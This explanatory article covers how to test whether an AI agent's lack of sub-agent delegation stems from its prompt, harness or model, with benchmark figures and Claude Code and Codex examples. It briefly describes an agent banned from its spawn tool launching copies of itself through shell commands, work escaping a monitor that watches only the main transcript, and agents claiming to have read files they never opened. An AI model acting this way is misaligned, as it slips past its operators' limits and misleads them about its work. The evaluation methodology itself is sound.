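# Testing whether an agent's failure to use sub-agents comes from its prompt

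## Sub-agents and the reasons an agent may never use them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, until its task ends. Many agents can also delegate by starting sub-agents, which are separate agent runs that each do part of the task and return a result. Delegation can shorten a long job and leave the main agent with less to process. But in some evaluations, agents never delegate. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that sets coding agents AI-engineering tasks, two agents had permission to use sub-agents on one task and neither started any.

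A zero count like that doesn't show why the agent never used sub-agents. The model might be unable to delegate, or it might be able to but never do so unasked. Or a sentence in its instructions might have stopped it from delegating, in which case the zero is a prompting artifact, meaning that other reasonable wording would change it. Telling these explanations apart takes an experiment, which first requires defining a few terms.

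### Models, harnesses and prompts

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, explains that a model has no memory between calls and cannot run anything by itself. The harness is the software around the model that turns it into an agent by supplying its instructions and tools and running its actions. It works in a loop. The harness sends the model text, and the model's answer may include a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command". The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the text and calls the model again.

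Part of that text is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model before the user's request. The harness also supplies tool descriptions and often instruction files from the user's project. A one-line request is therefore a small addition to a much longer set of instructions, any of which can affect whether the agent delegates.

Writers use the word "harness" differently. Hugging Face's glossary distinguishes the "scaffolding" (prompts, tool descriptions, memory) from the "harness" that runs the loop, but notes that product makers tend to call the whole thing a harness, which is simpler. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that hands out test tasks, records the steps and grades the results.

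### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wants to change how a large program handles logins, and nobody remembers how the existing code works. *Create custom subagents*, part of the product's documentation, describes what happens if the main agent delegates searching the code to a sub-agent.

The harness gives the main agent a spawn tool, which the agent calls to start a sub-agent. In Claude Code this tool is named Agent, and it comes with short descriptions of the available kinds of sub-agent. When the main agent calls the tool, it writes a brief, such as "find every place where the program checks a password and summarize how each one works". The harness then starts a new run with an empty context (the text available to a model at a given moment) and adds the sub-agent's own system prompt, the brief and usually the project's instruction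 files. The sub-agent doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read, unless it is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation. It then runs its own loop of tool calls, in which it may read forty files. When it finishes, the harness passes its final report back to the main agent, and the forty files never enter the main agent's context.

Other systems follow much the same pattern. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long web research, the main agent submits a brief through a tool named call_sub_agent and gets a report in return. It cannot see the steps in between, so it has to rely on the report. If the report cited no sources, the main agent could not tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one.

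*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) lists three advantages of sub-agents: each one has a fresh context, so the system as a whole can hold more; a large problem can be split into smaller, easier ones; and independent pieces can run at the same time. But every sub-agent uses tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

"Delegation" can also have a broader meaning. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats it as a transfer of authority and responsibility, with trust and accountability between the parties, and includes handovers to humans and to unfamiliar outside agents. For counting, it is enough that a sub-agent started and received work.

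### Who makes the decision

Harnesses differ widely in how much of this they leave to the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. It classifies 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions, based on the source code of each at a fixed version. One dimension is who decides what happens next. In Aider the user decides, and the model has no callable tools. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover the program runs the model through set phases, in nine others the model picks its own next action, and Prometheus mixes these two arrangements.

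Only five of the 13 can start sub-agents explicitly, each by a different mechanism. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, gives the model the most control, with separate tools for starting a sub-agent, sending it input, waiting for it and closing it. OpenCode has the model choose from a set of specialists, such as a planner and an explorer, while the harness fixes what each may do. OpenHands treats delegation as another action in its shared event log. Cline offers two simple tools. Gemini CLI runs the sub-agent in a separate loop with a deadline, and gives it one last turn to answer when time runs out. Prometheus also passes work down to nested parts of its program, but its designers fixed that structure in advance.

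The number of sub-agent calls in a run is evidence about the model only if the model's own output starts the sub-agents. Aider's count will be zero whatever the model does, and Prometheus makes nested calls because its programmers designed it to. Even when the model does start the sub-agents, the harness affects the count. Rombaut points out that the same model behaves differently depending on how many tools it has, how the harness manages its context and what kind of loop surrounds it. A claim that a model does not delegate therefore nearly always means that it did not delegate on the tasks tested, in that harness and with those instructions.

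### Agents that start copies of themselves

In recursive self-invocation, an agent delegates to a new instance of the same model or agent, which may do the same in turn. Gandhi and colleagues describe it as a tree. The root is an agent working on the original task *X*. Its output determines how many children it starts and what sub-tasks *X*₁, …, *Xₙ* they work on, and each child may start children of its own. Since *n* can be zero, the agent may also work alone. A zero count means that every tree in a set of runs consists only of its root.

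In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a model examines a very long prompt through code and calls itself on snippets of it. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) goes further by making every sub-agent a full harness, with the same tools and the same ability to spawn sub-agents as its parent.

An agent can delegate to models other than copies of itself. Claude Code, for instance, can assign a sub-agent to a smaller and cheaper model than the one running the main conversation. An evaluator who counts only copies of the main model would miss this delegation.

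Designers also limit how many levels of sub-agents can be created. Sub-agents in SearchSwarm have no spawn tool, so delegation stops after one level. Codex also defaults to one level, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation, though users can raise the limit. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* has a default limit of three. In Claude Code, a sub-agent five levels down does not receive the Agent tool, and no setting changes that. A test of Codex with its default settings would therefore find no sub-agents created by other sub-agents, whatever the model would otherwise do.

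### Can it, and does it unasked?

A model's capability to delegate is easy to confuse with its disposition to delegate. Capability is whether the model can delegate at all, and disposition is how often it does so under a stated range of prompts that neither ask for delegation nor forbid it.

Evaluators use prompts, tools, budget or training to make a model show what it can do, which is called elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists elicitation techniques, including prompts that encourage breaking a task into parts, access to a command line, and setups in which several instances of a model criticize each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. An evaluator who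 skips them may wrongly conclude that a model is weak when the setup is the problem.

Testing an agent's disposition to use sub-agents requires a prompt that leaves the choice to the agent, because a prompt that orders delegation doesn't show what the agent would do without the order. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), all 600 runs across six models contained at least one sub-agent when the instructions required them. This shows that those models can start sub-agents, but not how often they would do so unasked, which the study examines separately under natural prompts.

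Hugging Face's glossary has a useful term here, borrowed from reinforcement learning. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in any given situation, and in an agent it depends on the prompts and tools as well as on the model's weights. Disposition can then be written as an average:

*D* = the mean, over all prompts *p* in the stated range, of Pr(a run contains at least one delegation | *p*)

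A test with one prompt measures one term of that average. If that prompt bans sub-agents, it falls outside the range, and the run measures whether the agent obeys the ban.

Capability also comes in degrees. A model may well manage the easy part, sending a valid spawn call, but fail at the harder parts, such as writing a brief that a newcomer to the task can act on and making good use of what comes back. Gandhi and colleagues observe that developers typically do not train models to judge when delegation is useful, how to frame a sub-task or how to combine the results.

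### Seven explanations of a zero count

When no run in an evaluation contains a sub-agent, at least seven explanations are open.

1. The tool was missing. A Claude Code agent whose tool list leaves out Agent cannot start a sub-agent, whatever its prompt contains.
2. Delegation happened but went unrecorded. OpenAI's documentation describes an editor extension that does not yet display sub-agent activity, so a person watching there would see none.
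3. An instruction forbade it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* also prohibited delegation in 600 runs, and none of them contained any.
4. Nothing in the prompt suggested it. Anthropic advises users who want more delegation to put a phrase like "use proactively" in a sub-agent's description, and a setup without any such hint may get less.
5. The task did not reward it. Correcting a typo in one file takes less effort than briefing somebody else to do it.
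6. The model does not volunteer it. The tool is present, no rule stands in the way, sub-agents would help, and the model still works alone under a whole range of neutral prompts.
7. The model cannot do it. Under a direct order to delegate, it produces calls that the harness cannot run, or briefs too vague for a sub-agent to use.

Some of these explanations are hard to separate, such as the fourth and sixth, which differ mostly in degree. If a mild mention that sub-agents exist is enough to make the agent delegate, the original prompt's silence was the obstacle, but if a variety of such mentions changes nothing, a low disposition to delegate becomes the better explanation. Causes can also combine. If a harness permits sub-agents only on request and the task prompt doesn't request them, the two together amount to a ban, even though neither contains one. Something like this may have happened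 in *Singularity-Bench*, where one of the two agents, running GPT-6.1 Sol, repeatedly generated reminders to use no sub-agents unless explicitly asked.

An agent that works alone may be using good judgment, depending on the task. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends against delegation for small tasks, for edits to the same file, and for sequences where each step needs the full output of the previous one. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) varied the number of agents and the depth of recursion on two benchmarks and found that increasing either tended to lower scores and use more tokens.

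Changing the prompt's wording can test only some of these explanations, most directly those about instructions. It will not restore a missing tool or fix a faulty log, and if the task gives no reason to delegate, it may lead the agent to create sub-agents that do nothing useful.

### What depends on the answer

A benchmark score may understate an agent's ability if a stray line in the prompt stopped it from using sub-agents. Sub-agents are one way to spend more computing power on a problem. AISI reports that standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Users with a different prompt may therefore get better results than the score suggests, but only where delegation helps. On *Singularity-Bench*'s task, requiring sub-agents did not by itself decide the outcome.

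The same doubt is more serious in a safety assessment. A test that finds a model incapable of some harmful task is little reassurance if the model worked alone only because of its instructions, since a skilled attacker can rewrite them. AISI's protocol makes the related point that malicious users differ widely in their ability to build things like multi-agent setups, and that evaluators should account for this when they judge risk.

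Developers who want more delegation need to know what is preventing it, because some remedies take far more work than others. If the obstacle is a sentence in the prompt, they can edit it in minutes and don't need to retrain the model. Reinforcement learning takes much more work. Gandhi and colleagues used it, and for models that start out delegating too little, they added a reward bonus proportional to the share of an agent's sub-tasks that succeed.

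The answer also affects how long a finding stays valid. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a release that added a "proactive" mode alongside the older rule of delegating only on explicit request. If an operator had concluded from earlier runs that the model never delegates, and monitored only the main agent's transcript, changing one setting could move much of the work to sub-agents the operator wasn't monitoring. Claude Code, at least, writes each sub-agent's transcript to a separate file.

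## Recording whether an agent delegated

Before changing a prompt to see whether an agent starts to delegate, an evaluator needs to know how often the agent delegated under the original prompt. The evaluator has to decide what to count as delegation and check that the count would include any that happened. Overlooking a sub-agent is especially harmful because it can lead the evaluator to record zero delegations by mistake, then spend a whole experiment trying to explain why the agent didn't delegate.

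### What to count

For a test of the model, a run contains a delegation if the model's own output started at least one sub-agent and gave it work. Models can do this in several ways, and some sub-agents start without the model choosing to start them.

An agent usually delegates by calling a spawn tool, which is named Agent in Claude Code, spawn_agent in Codex, and spawn_subagent in Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. The name can also change between versions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code logged these calls as "Task" before version 2.1.63 and now logs them as "Agent", although the list of tools at the start of a session still has "Task". A script that searches for only one name will find no delegation in logs that use the other.

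The number of calls can differ from the number of sub-agents because some calls fail and others start many sub-agents at once. By default, Claude Code returns an error if 20 sub-agents are already running, according to Anthropic. OpenAI describes an experimental Codex tool that reads a table and starts one sub-agent per row, so a single call on a table of 300 files would start 300 sub-agents. It is safer to count the sub-agents that started and tally failed calls separately, since a failed call still shows that the model tried to delegate.

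An agent that can run commands may also launch a copy of itself from the command line. Claude Code and Codex can be run without an interactive user through `claude -p` and `codex exec`. The log then contains an ordinary shell command and no spawn call. An agent can still do this after the spawn tool is removed, as long as the program is installed and can reach its provider. To find such copies, an evaluator has to search the agent's shell commands for the names of agent programs.

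Agents can also write code that calls a model. An agent with 200 documents to summarize might write a short loop that sends each one to a model and saves the summary. This hands over part of the work, even though a model that only returns text, without tools or a loop of its own, isn't strictly a sub-agent. The calls can be found in the agent's code, its network traffic and the provider's bill.

Finally, harnesses and users start some sub-agents themselves. Claude Code has a helper that runs when the user configures the status line, and Anthropic describes such helpers as typically invoked automatically. Their use isn't evidence of the model's disposition to delegate. Calls to Explore, a built-in sub-agent for searching code, are evidence, because the model decides when to make them.

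Each delegation route needs its own total, because a combined total would hide a switch from one route to another. For instance, an agent told not to use the Agent tool might launch copies of itself from the command line instead. Most published figures cover only one route. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents claim to have read files they never opened, and identified delegation only from spawn-tool calls.

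### Checking that the count could have been higher

The evaluator first has to confirm that the model receives the spawn tool. In Claude Code, the tool list at the start of a session is more reliable evidence of this than a configuration file. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on accounting tasks in two harnesses, only one of which had tools for starting sub-agents. Claude Fable 5 delegated in 89 percent of its runs in that harness. In the other, a count of spawn calls would have been zero for every model because none could call a sub-agent.

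Permissions and limits also affect whether an agent can delegate. Anthropic notes that a user can block all use of the Agent tool with a single rule in Claude Code's settings. Depth limits matter when testing whether sub-agents start their own sub-agents. Claude Code now allows three layers below the main conversation by default, and users can change that number. An earlier version had a fixed limit of five, so the same test can run under a different limit after an update.

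Permissions can also stop a sub-agent after it has started. When Codex runs without a user present, as it usually does in an evaluation, any action that needs fresh approval fails, and the main agent receives the error. An agent might start one sub-agent, find that the sub-agent can't do anything useful, and do the rest of the work itself. That run would still count as one where the agent delegated, but the number of sub-agents would partly reflect the approval settings.

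The third check is that the evaluator collects the sub-agents' own logs. The main agent's log shows the calls it made, but without a sub-agent's log it is easy to miss the sub-agent's calls to further sub-agents and any sign that it did the work. Claude Code deletes sub-agents' transcript files after 30 days by default, and an evaluator who runs agents in disposable containers and saves only the main transcript will lose them much sooner. The evaluator can also track sub-agents through their messages, which carry the identifier of the call that started them, or through logging scripts, called hooks, which Claude Code can run whenever a sub-agent starts or stops. Anthropic says that hooks running inside a sub-agent receive its identifier and type, which helps to separate the model's choices from automatic helpers.

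If delegation means that a sub-agent started and received work, a run should count as delegated even if the sub-agent never reports back. Claude Code runs sub-agents in the background by default, so a main agent can finish before the results arrive. Something like this seems to have happened in OverclaimBench, where eight of the 200 runs with the DeepSeek and Qwen models delivered no review at first. Some ended with a message that work was still under way, and three DeepSeek runs stopped early without a delegated review. OverclaimBench reran all eight, which makes sense for a study of finished reviews. In a study of delegation, rerunning could replace a run that contained a sub-agent with one that didn't, so the original run should count.

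The last check is a positive control, a run in which delegation is certain to occur, using the same software, settings and logging as the real test. If the detector finds no delegation there, its zeros elsewhere are not evidence that the agent didn't delegate. Asking for a sub-agent is a weak control because the model might not comply. Anthropic writes that Claude "typically" delegates when a user names a sub-agent in ordinary language, but that typing @ followed by the sub-agent's name guarantees that it runs. An empty result after an @-mention therefore points to a problem with the setup or the detector, not the model.

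OverclaimBench has a control of this kind in a companion experiment that required sub-agents in some runs and prohibited them in others. In all 600 runs that required them, the researchers captured at least one sub-agent's session and the files it read, so the control tested the collection of sub-agents' logs as well as the search for spawn calls. They found no sub-agents in the 600 runs that prohibited them, which is evidence against false alarms. The experiment covered only Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, so it supports counts of zero only from those two harnesses.

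All this is best done before the main runs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They learned only after the runs, from an automated search of the logs, that one agent's prompt included examples from the benchmark itself, and they had to discard that agent's results. They also warn that the software around a model can fail silently and make the model look worse than it is. On two of the benchmarks, almost every completed run included at least one failed tool call. If spawn calls fail that often, a count of successful delegations may be low even though the model tried to delegate.

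### Share of runs and number of sub-agents

Two different measurements go by the name of a delegation rate. If there are *N* runs and run *i* contains *sᵢ* sub-agents, they are:

Share of runs with delegation = (number of runs in which *sᵢ* ≥ 1) / *N*

Sub-agents per run = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s_N*) / *N*

The share of runs with any delegation and the average number of sub-agents per run are both zero when an agent never delegates, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose that in 100 runs, one agent starts 50 sub-agents in a single run and none in the rest, while another starts one sub-agent in each of 50 runs. Both average 0.5 sub-agents per run, but the shares are 1 percent and 50 percent. The share is the better measure of an agent's disposition to delegate, because it estimates how likely a run is to contain any delegation. The average is more useful for predicting cost.

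Benchek and colleagues report both the share of runs that delegated and the average number of sub-agents per task. Fable 5 delegated in 89 percent of runs and started an average of 4.9 sub-agents per task, or about 5.5 per delegating run. Kimi K2.7 Code and Muse Spark 1.1 delegated in 37 to 40 percent of runs and averaged 1.1 to 1.4 sub-agents per task, or roughly three per delegating run. A prompt change could affect either measure without the other. For example, it might lead an agent that already delegates to start more sub-agents but have no effect on runs in which it works alone.

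Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of OverclaimBench's five tasks on security grounds, so the benchmark has 40 runs for it instead of 100. Including the 60 refusals in *N* would make its count of zero delegations look better supported than it is, because a model that refuses a task has nothing to delegate.

### How often agents delegate unasked

OverclaimBench reports the broadest set of spontaneous delegation rates. In each of its five tasks, an agent was told to review 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief on a subject such as the security of a billing service or the correctness of a collection of proofs. The prompts neither required nor prohibited sub-agents. Each model did each task 20 times, apart from the ones Gemini refused.

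| Model | Harness | Runs with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 61 of 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 53 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 45 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 44 of 100 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 5 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0 of 100 |
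| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | Codex | 0 of 100 each |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 0 of 40 |

The models ran in different harnesses, so the table doesn't rank them by their own tendency to delegate. The researchers chose each company's own product to test the agents as customers use them, and each product has its own system prompt, tools and rules. The difference between Sonnet 5's 61 runs and the GPT models' zeros could come from the models, from the instructions in Claude Code and Codex, or from both. The table can't separate these causes, because no GPT model ran in Claude Code and no Claude model ran in Codex.

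The four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) make a better comparison, since they all ran in Claude Code. The three Claude models also ran in Claude Code, but for Opus 5 alone, it adds an instruction to the system prompt not to call the Agent tool unless asked. Opus 5's zero therefore isn't directly comparable to Sonnet 5's 61.

Some zeros are also better supported than others. The positive control covers Opus 5 and the GPT models. Grok 4.6 had no positive control, but its five delegating runs show that the detector worked in Grok Build. Gemini had neither a positive control nor a delegating run, and the paper names a spawn tool for every harness except Antigravity, Google's command-line agent. Gemini's zero might only mean that it had no tool to call.

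Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in a single harness, which makes it easier to separate the model's effect from the harness's. They built the harness with Ramp, a finance software company, and gave it sub-agents that can read files but not change them. Delegation rates still varied widely. Fable 5 delegated in 89 percent of runs, followed by GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 at 69 to 89 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 came last at 12 to 13 percent. The researchers interpret delegation "more as a model trait" than as something that raises scores. Because the harness was the same, the models themselves probably account for much of the spread. But the pattern may not hold in other harnesses or kinds of work, since models may react differently to the same instructions.

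### Why a zero from one setup is hard to generalize

Two models have delegation rates from both studies, and both delegated more often in the accounting runs than in the file reviews. Fable 5 delegated in 44 percent of the file reviews and 89 percent of the accounting runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro delegated in none of its 40 file reviews and about one in eight accounting runs. The tasks, tools and instructions all changed between the studies, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the increase. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero in OverclaimBench that the model doesn't delegate.

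Whether an agent delegates can depend on the task alone, even with the same model, harness and version. Grok 4.6 delegated in 5 of its 20 attempts at the proof review and in none of its 80 attempts at the other tasks. The proof review was also the largest task. Its roughly 381,000 tokens would fill 76 percent of Grok's context window, while no other task would fill more than 27 percent. Grok may have started sub-agents because the material came close to filling its context window, although the researchers didn't test this. If they had left out the proof review, they would have listed Grok as a model that never delegates.

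Results can also vary with the software version. Since version 2.1.302, Claude can delegate by starting forks in applications built on Claude Code's development kit, with no configuration needed. OverclaimBench used version 2.1.219 and recorded the exact model, software version and date of every run. Without such a record, someone repeating the test couldn't tell whether a different result came from a change in the model or in the harness.

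The zeros for GPT-5.6 remain the hardest to interpret. The positive control rules out a broken detector and shows that these models can start sub-agents in Codex. APEX-Accounting doesn't provide a second measurement, because GPT-5.6 Sol never ran in the harness that had sub-agents. The remaining possibility is that Codex's own instructions discouraged delegation, and a neutral request from the user doesn't remove those instructions.

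## Instructions about delegation already in the agent's software

Claude Code sends the model the user's request along with text from its system prompt, project files, memory and other sources, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). An evaluator who overlooks a sentence about sub-agents in any of these sources may mistake the sentence's effect for a trait of the model.

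### Where to look

The system prompt is the obvious place to start, but a harness may send different system prompts to different models. Anthropic removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. An older model in the same version of Claude Code may therefore receive far more instructions.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. Claude Code used to explain some tools in both the system prompt and the tool's description, but Anthropic now prefers to use only the description. A rule about when to call the Agent tool could therefore reach the model without appearing in the system prompt. Claude Code also leaves out the full definitions of some tools until the agent searches for them, so the first request of a run doesn't contain every full definition.

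The descriptions of the available sub-agents also affect delegation. Codex requires a description for each custom sub-agent, which OpenAI treats as guidance on when to use that sub-agent. A developer's computer may have several sub-agents whose descriptions encourage delegation, while an evaluator's fresh container has only the built-in ones. The same model and software might then delegate less in the evaluation than for the developer.

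Project files, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, contain instructions from the people who work on a program. A benchmark built from real programs can include these files, and an instruction in one of them might affect delegation on a single task. Sub-agents may read it too. OpenAI warns that if users raise Codex's depth limit, a broad instruction to delegate can lead to "repeated fan-out", with sub-agents starting more sub-agents.

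Harnesses also insert reminders while the agent works. In *System Prompt breaking reliable Subagent Spawning*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complains that sub-agents no longer reliably start further sub-agents, even when their prompts ask them to. The user found a reminder in the context not to start sub-agents "unless requested by the user or parent". Rentier Digital's blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* (2026) attributes sub-agents' refusals to three sentences that Claude Code added to every file they read. Users can add reminders too, with a script that attaches extra text to each of their messages.

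The user's request is added to these instructions, and any of them can contradict each other. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests with several conflicting instructions, for example about whether to write comments in code. Models resolve such conflicts differently. When a Cursor user calls a sub-agent by name, Cursor adds text asking the main agent to delegate. In *Manual /subagent invocation incorrectly injects subagent_delegation_context, causing unnecessary self-delegation*, this text led an agent to delegate work that the user wanted it to do directly. In *Agent ignores explicit /subagent invocation and fulfills request directly*, a different model in a different version of Cursor did the work itself despite the added text, which a forum reply called a hint and not an enforcement.

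The same words can also affect some models more strongly than others. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models, and advises developers to soften emphatic instructions to use a tool. An instruction that an evaluator finds in the agent's software is therefore only a possible cause of a zero. To learn whether it was the cause, the evaluator has to remove or change it and run the tasks again.

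### Capturing what the model receives

An evaluator can read Codex's prompts in its open-source code. Claude Code isn't open source, and Anthropic doesn't publish its system prompts, as *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) notes. Piebald AI extracts them from the compiled program and publishes them. The extracted text is exact except for parts that Claude Code fills in during a session, such as the list of available sub-agents. But a collection of all a program's prompts doesn't show which ones a particular model receives.

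The most direct method is to record the requests that the harness sends. An evaluator can use a logging proxy, a program that passes each request to the model's provider and keeps a copy. The copy contains the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, including any reminders. Keeping every request from the run is useful because reminders and some tool definitions arrive late. Some requests are separate from the agent's own work. Sung found in *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic* that Claude Code also called the model to generate information about the conversation and to suggest what the user might type next.

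The evaluator can then search the requests for words such as "agent", "delegate", "spawn" and "parallel", and read the passages around them. The evaluator can also compare the first requests from two models doing the same task in the same version of the harness. Any difference between them comes from the harness treating the models differently. Comparing one model's requests for the same task across two versions shows what the update changed.

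*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* makes the second kind of comparison, between versions 1.x and 2.0. The update added 7 lines to the system prompt and removed 26, and it added 70 lines to the tool descriptions and removed 88. Comparing only the system prompts would miss more than four-fifths of the changed lines.

Recording the version number may not be enough to reproduce the text later. Claude Code fetches feature flags, switches that Anthropic can change on its servers, so the same version can behave differently from one day to the next. Since November 6, 2026, users have been able to turn off the fetching, which sets every flag to the default built into the program. A tracker kept by yurukusa (2026), a Claude Code user, also lists reports that servers have supplied some of the prompt text since version 2.1.150, and notes that Anthropic called this intentional. The tracker is weaker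 evidence than Anthropic's changelog, but it is another reason to save the requests.

Recording can also change what the harness sends. Anthropic's changelog lists gateways (servers placed between Claude Code and the model) among the setups in which Claude Code doesn't fetch feature flags. If Claude Code treats a logging proxy as a gateway, the recorded instructions may differ from those in unrecorded runs. Recording the evaluation's own runs is therefore safer than making a separate recording beforehand. The same issue could affect comparisons between models. In OverclaimBench, the open-weight models ran in Claude Code but on other companies' servers, so they may not have received exactly the same instructions as the Claude models.

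### Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code

Opus 5 is the clearest example of an agent whose failure to use sub-agents may come from its software. It started none in OverclaimBench's neutral runs, although Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 often did in the same version of Claude Code. The study's only explanation, given in a footnote, is that Opus 5 "appears not to call subagents unless explicitly asked to". That behavior could come from either the model or its instructions.

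*Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so developers should specify which situations warrant delegation or limit the number of sub-agents. It also says that Claude Code adds a delegation instruction for Opus 5, but only when it uses its standard system prompt. Developers who build on Claude Code and replace that prompt have to write their own instruction. The guide offers sample wording for this, but doesn't give the wording that Claude Code uses.

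The wording comes from bug report 80988, which a user, Elaye Karstadt, filed on Claude Code's GitHub page in July 2026. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites the report by its title. Karstadt reports that version 2.1.219 adds the sentence "Do not call the AgentTool unless the user requested it" for Opus 5 only, and that this overrides users' own delegation policies with no way to opt out. Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?*, found the report still open on July 31 and advised readers to treat it as a user's diagnosis, not an official statement. Anthropic confirms that an instruction exists, but the exact words, and the claim that only Opus 5 receives them, rest on Karstadt's report.

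OverclaimBench's results fit those words well. A rule against delegating unless the user asks would explain why Opus 5 never delegated in the benchmark's runs but did in every run of the companion experiment, where the user's prompt required sub-agents. The sample instruction in Anthropic's guide allows delegation for large, independent tasks "such as a wide multi-file investigation", which describes OverclaimBench's file reviews. If Claude Code had used similar wording, Opus 5 would probably have delegated in at least some of the benchmark's runs.

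Comparisons of software versions leave some doubt about which models received the rule. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), a third-party summary of changes in the July 19 release, describes a new instruction not to start sub-agents unless the user asks or names a type of sub-agent. It also describes an instruction not to treat a request for a "thorough" answer as a reason to start several. Claude Code didn't support Opus 5 until the July 24 release. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.219* (2026) describes milder guidance in that release, which is to use parallel sub-agents for sizeable, independent pieces of work and avoid several for one small job.

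If the strict rule from July 19 still applied to every model in version 2.1.219, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 broke it in about half of their runs. The other possibility is that only Opus 5 received the rule, so the other two models had no such rule to break. This second reading is simpler and agrees with Karstadt's report. A list of changes to the program can't confirm it, but recording one request from each of the three models would.

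Going back to an earlier version wouldn't settle the matter either, because Opus 5 requires version 2.1.219 or later, according to Anthropic (2026). The newsletter Vibe Coding Weekly reported that the same version raised the number of sub-agent levels from one to three, which makes more delegation possible, so news about the release wouldn't have warned an evaluator to expect less.

The zero does show that the product, Opus 5 in Claude Code 2.1.219, rarely or never delegates on these five tasks when the user hasn't asked it to. If Karstadt's wording is right, the zero also shows that Opus 5 consistently followed the instruction in long runs where delegation would have been reasonable.

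It doesn't show how often Opus 5 would delegate without the instruction, but there are good reasons to expect a rate well above zero. The earlier Opus 4.8 delegated in most of its runs in the accounting study by Benchek and colleagues, and Anthropic describes Opus 5 as more ready to delegate than earlier models. However, Anthropic gives no figures, and the accounting study used different tasks and a different harness, so neither source can replace a direct test.

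### The documented defaults of Codex and other Claude models

OpenAI had documented a rule that would explain the GPT-5.6 models' zeros in OverclaimBench. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that Codex "doesn't spawn subagents automatically" and should use them only when the user explicitly asks for sub-agents or parallel work, and its June documentation repeated the rule. Under this rule, Codex should not delegate when the prompt is neutral.

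The rule soon became one option among several. Codex 0.142 added the "proactive" mode that Vaughan described, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 mentions an "ultra mode in Codex", which it compares to a feature that lets one GPT-5.6 instance coordinate several sub-agents in parallel. OverclaimBench used a later version, Codex 0.144.1. Its zeros would be expected if the older rule was still the default, but they are little evidence of how GPT-5.6 would behave in the other modes. A claim that Codex doesn't delegate unasked now has to specify the version and mode.

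Documentation like this is helpful but doesn't show where the rule is. OpenAI could have put it in the system prompt, in the description of the spawn tool, or into the model itself through training. An evaluator can remove it from the first two by editing text. If the rule was trained into the model, the model may keep following it after that text is gone, and the low rate of delegation would then be part of the model's disposition.

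Opus 4.7's tendency to use fewer sub-agents appears to be a default in the model itself. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 2026) listed "fewer subagents by default" among the changes from Opus 4.6 and described the model as more judicious about delegating. It recommended that users ask for parallel sub-agents when they want them, such as for reading many files. Anthropic presents this as a change in the model's behavior, but the post is about Claude Code and doesn't rule out a change in the prompts.

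By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.7 delegated less because of the model itself, while Opus 5 is more inclined to delegate but runs in Claude Code with an instruction about delegation. An evaluator who counted sub-agents in Claude Code could easily get wrong which model is more inclined to delegate. The counts also can't be carried over to newer models, since each may behave differently and may receive different instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists multi-agent tasks among the differences from Opus 5, and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also has guidance on sub-agents.

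### Testing a model or a product

Whether a vendor's default should count as part of the system under test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The difference can be written in terms of disposition. Let *u* be the user's request and *s* everything that the harness adds to it, with *s*₀ as the vendor's standard text. Then:

Disposition of the product = the mean, over neutral requests *u*, of Pr(a run contains at least one delegation | *s*₀, *u*)

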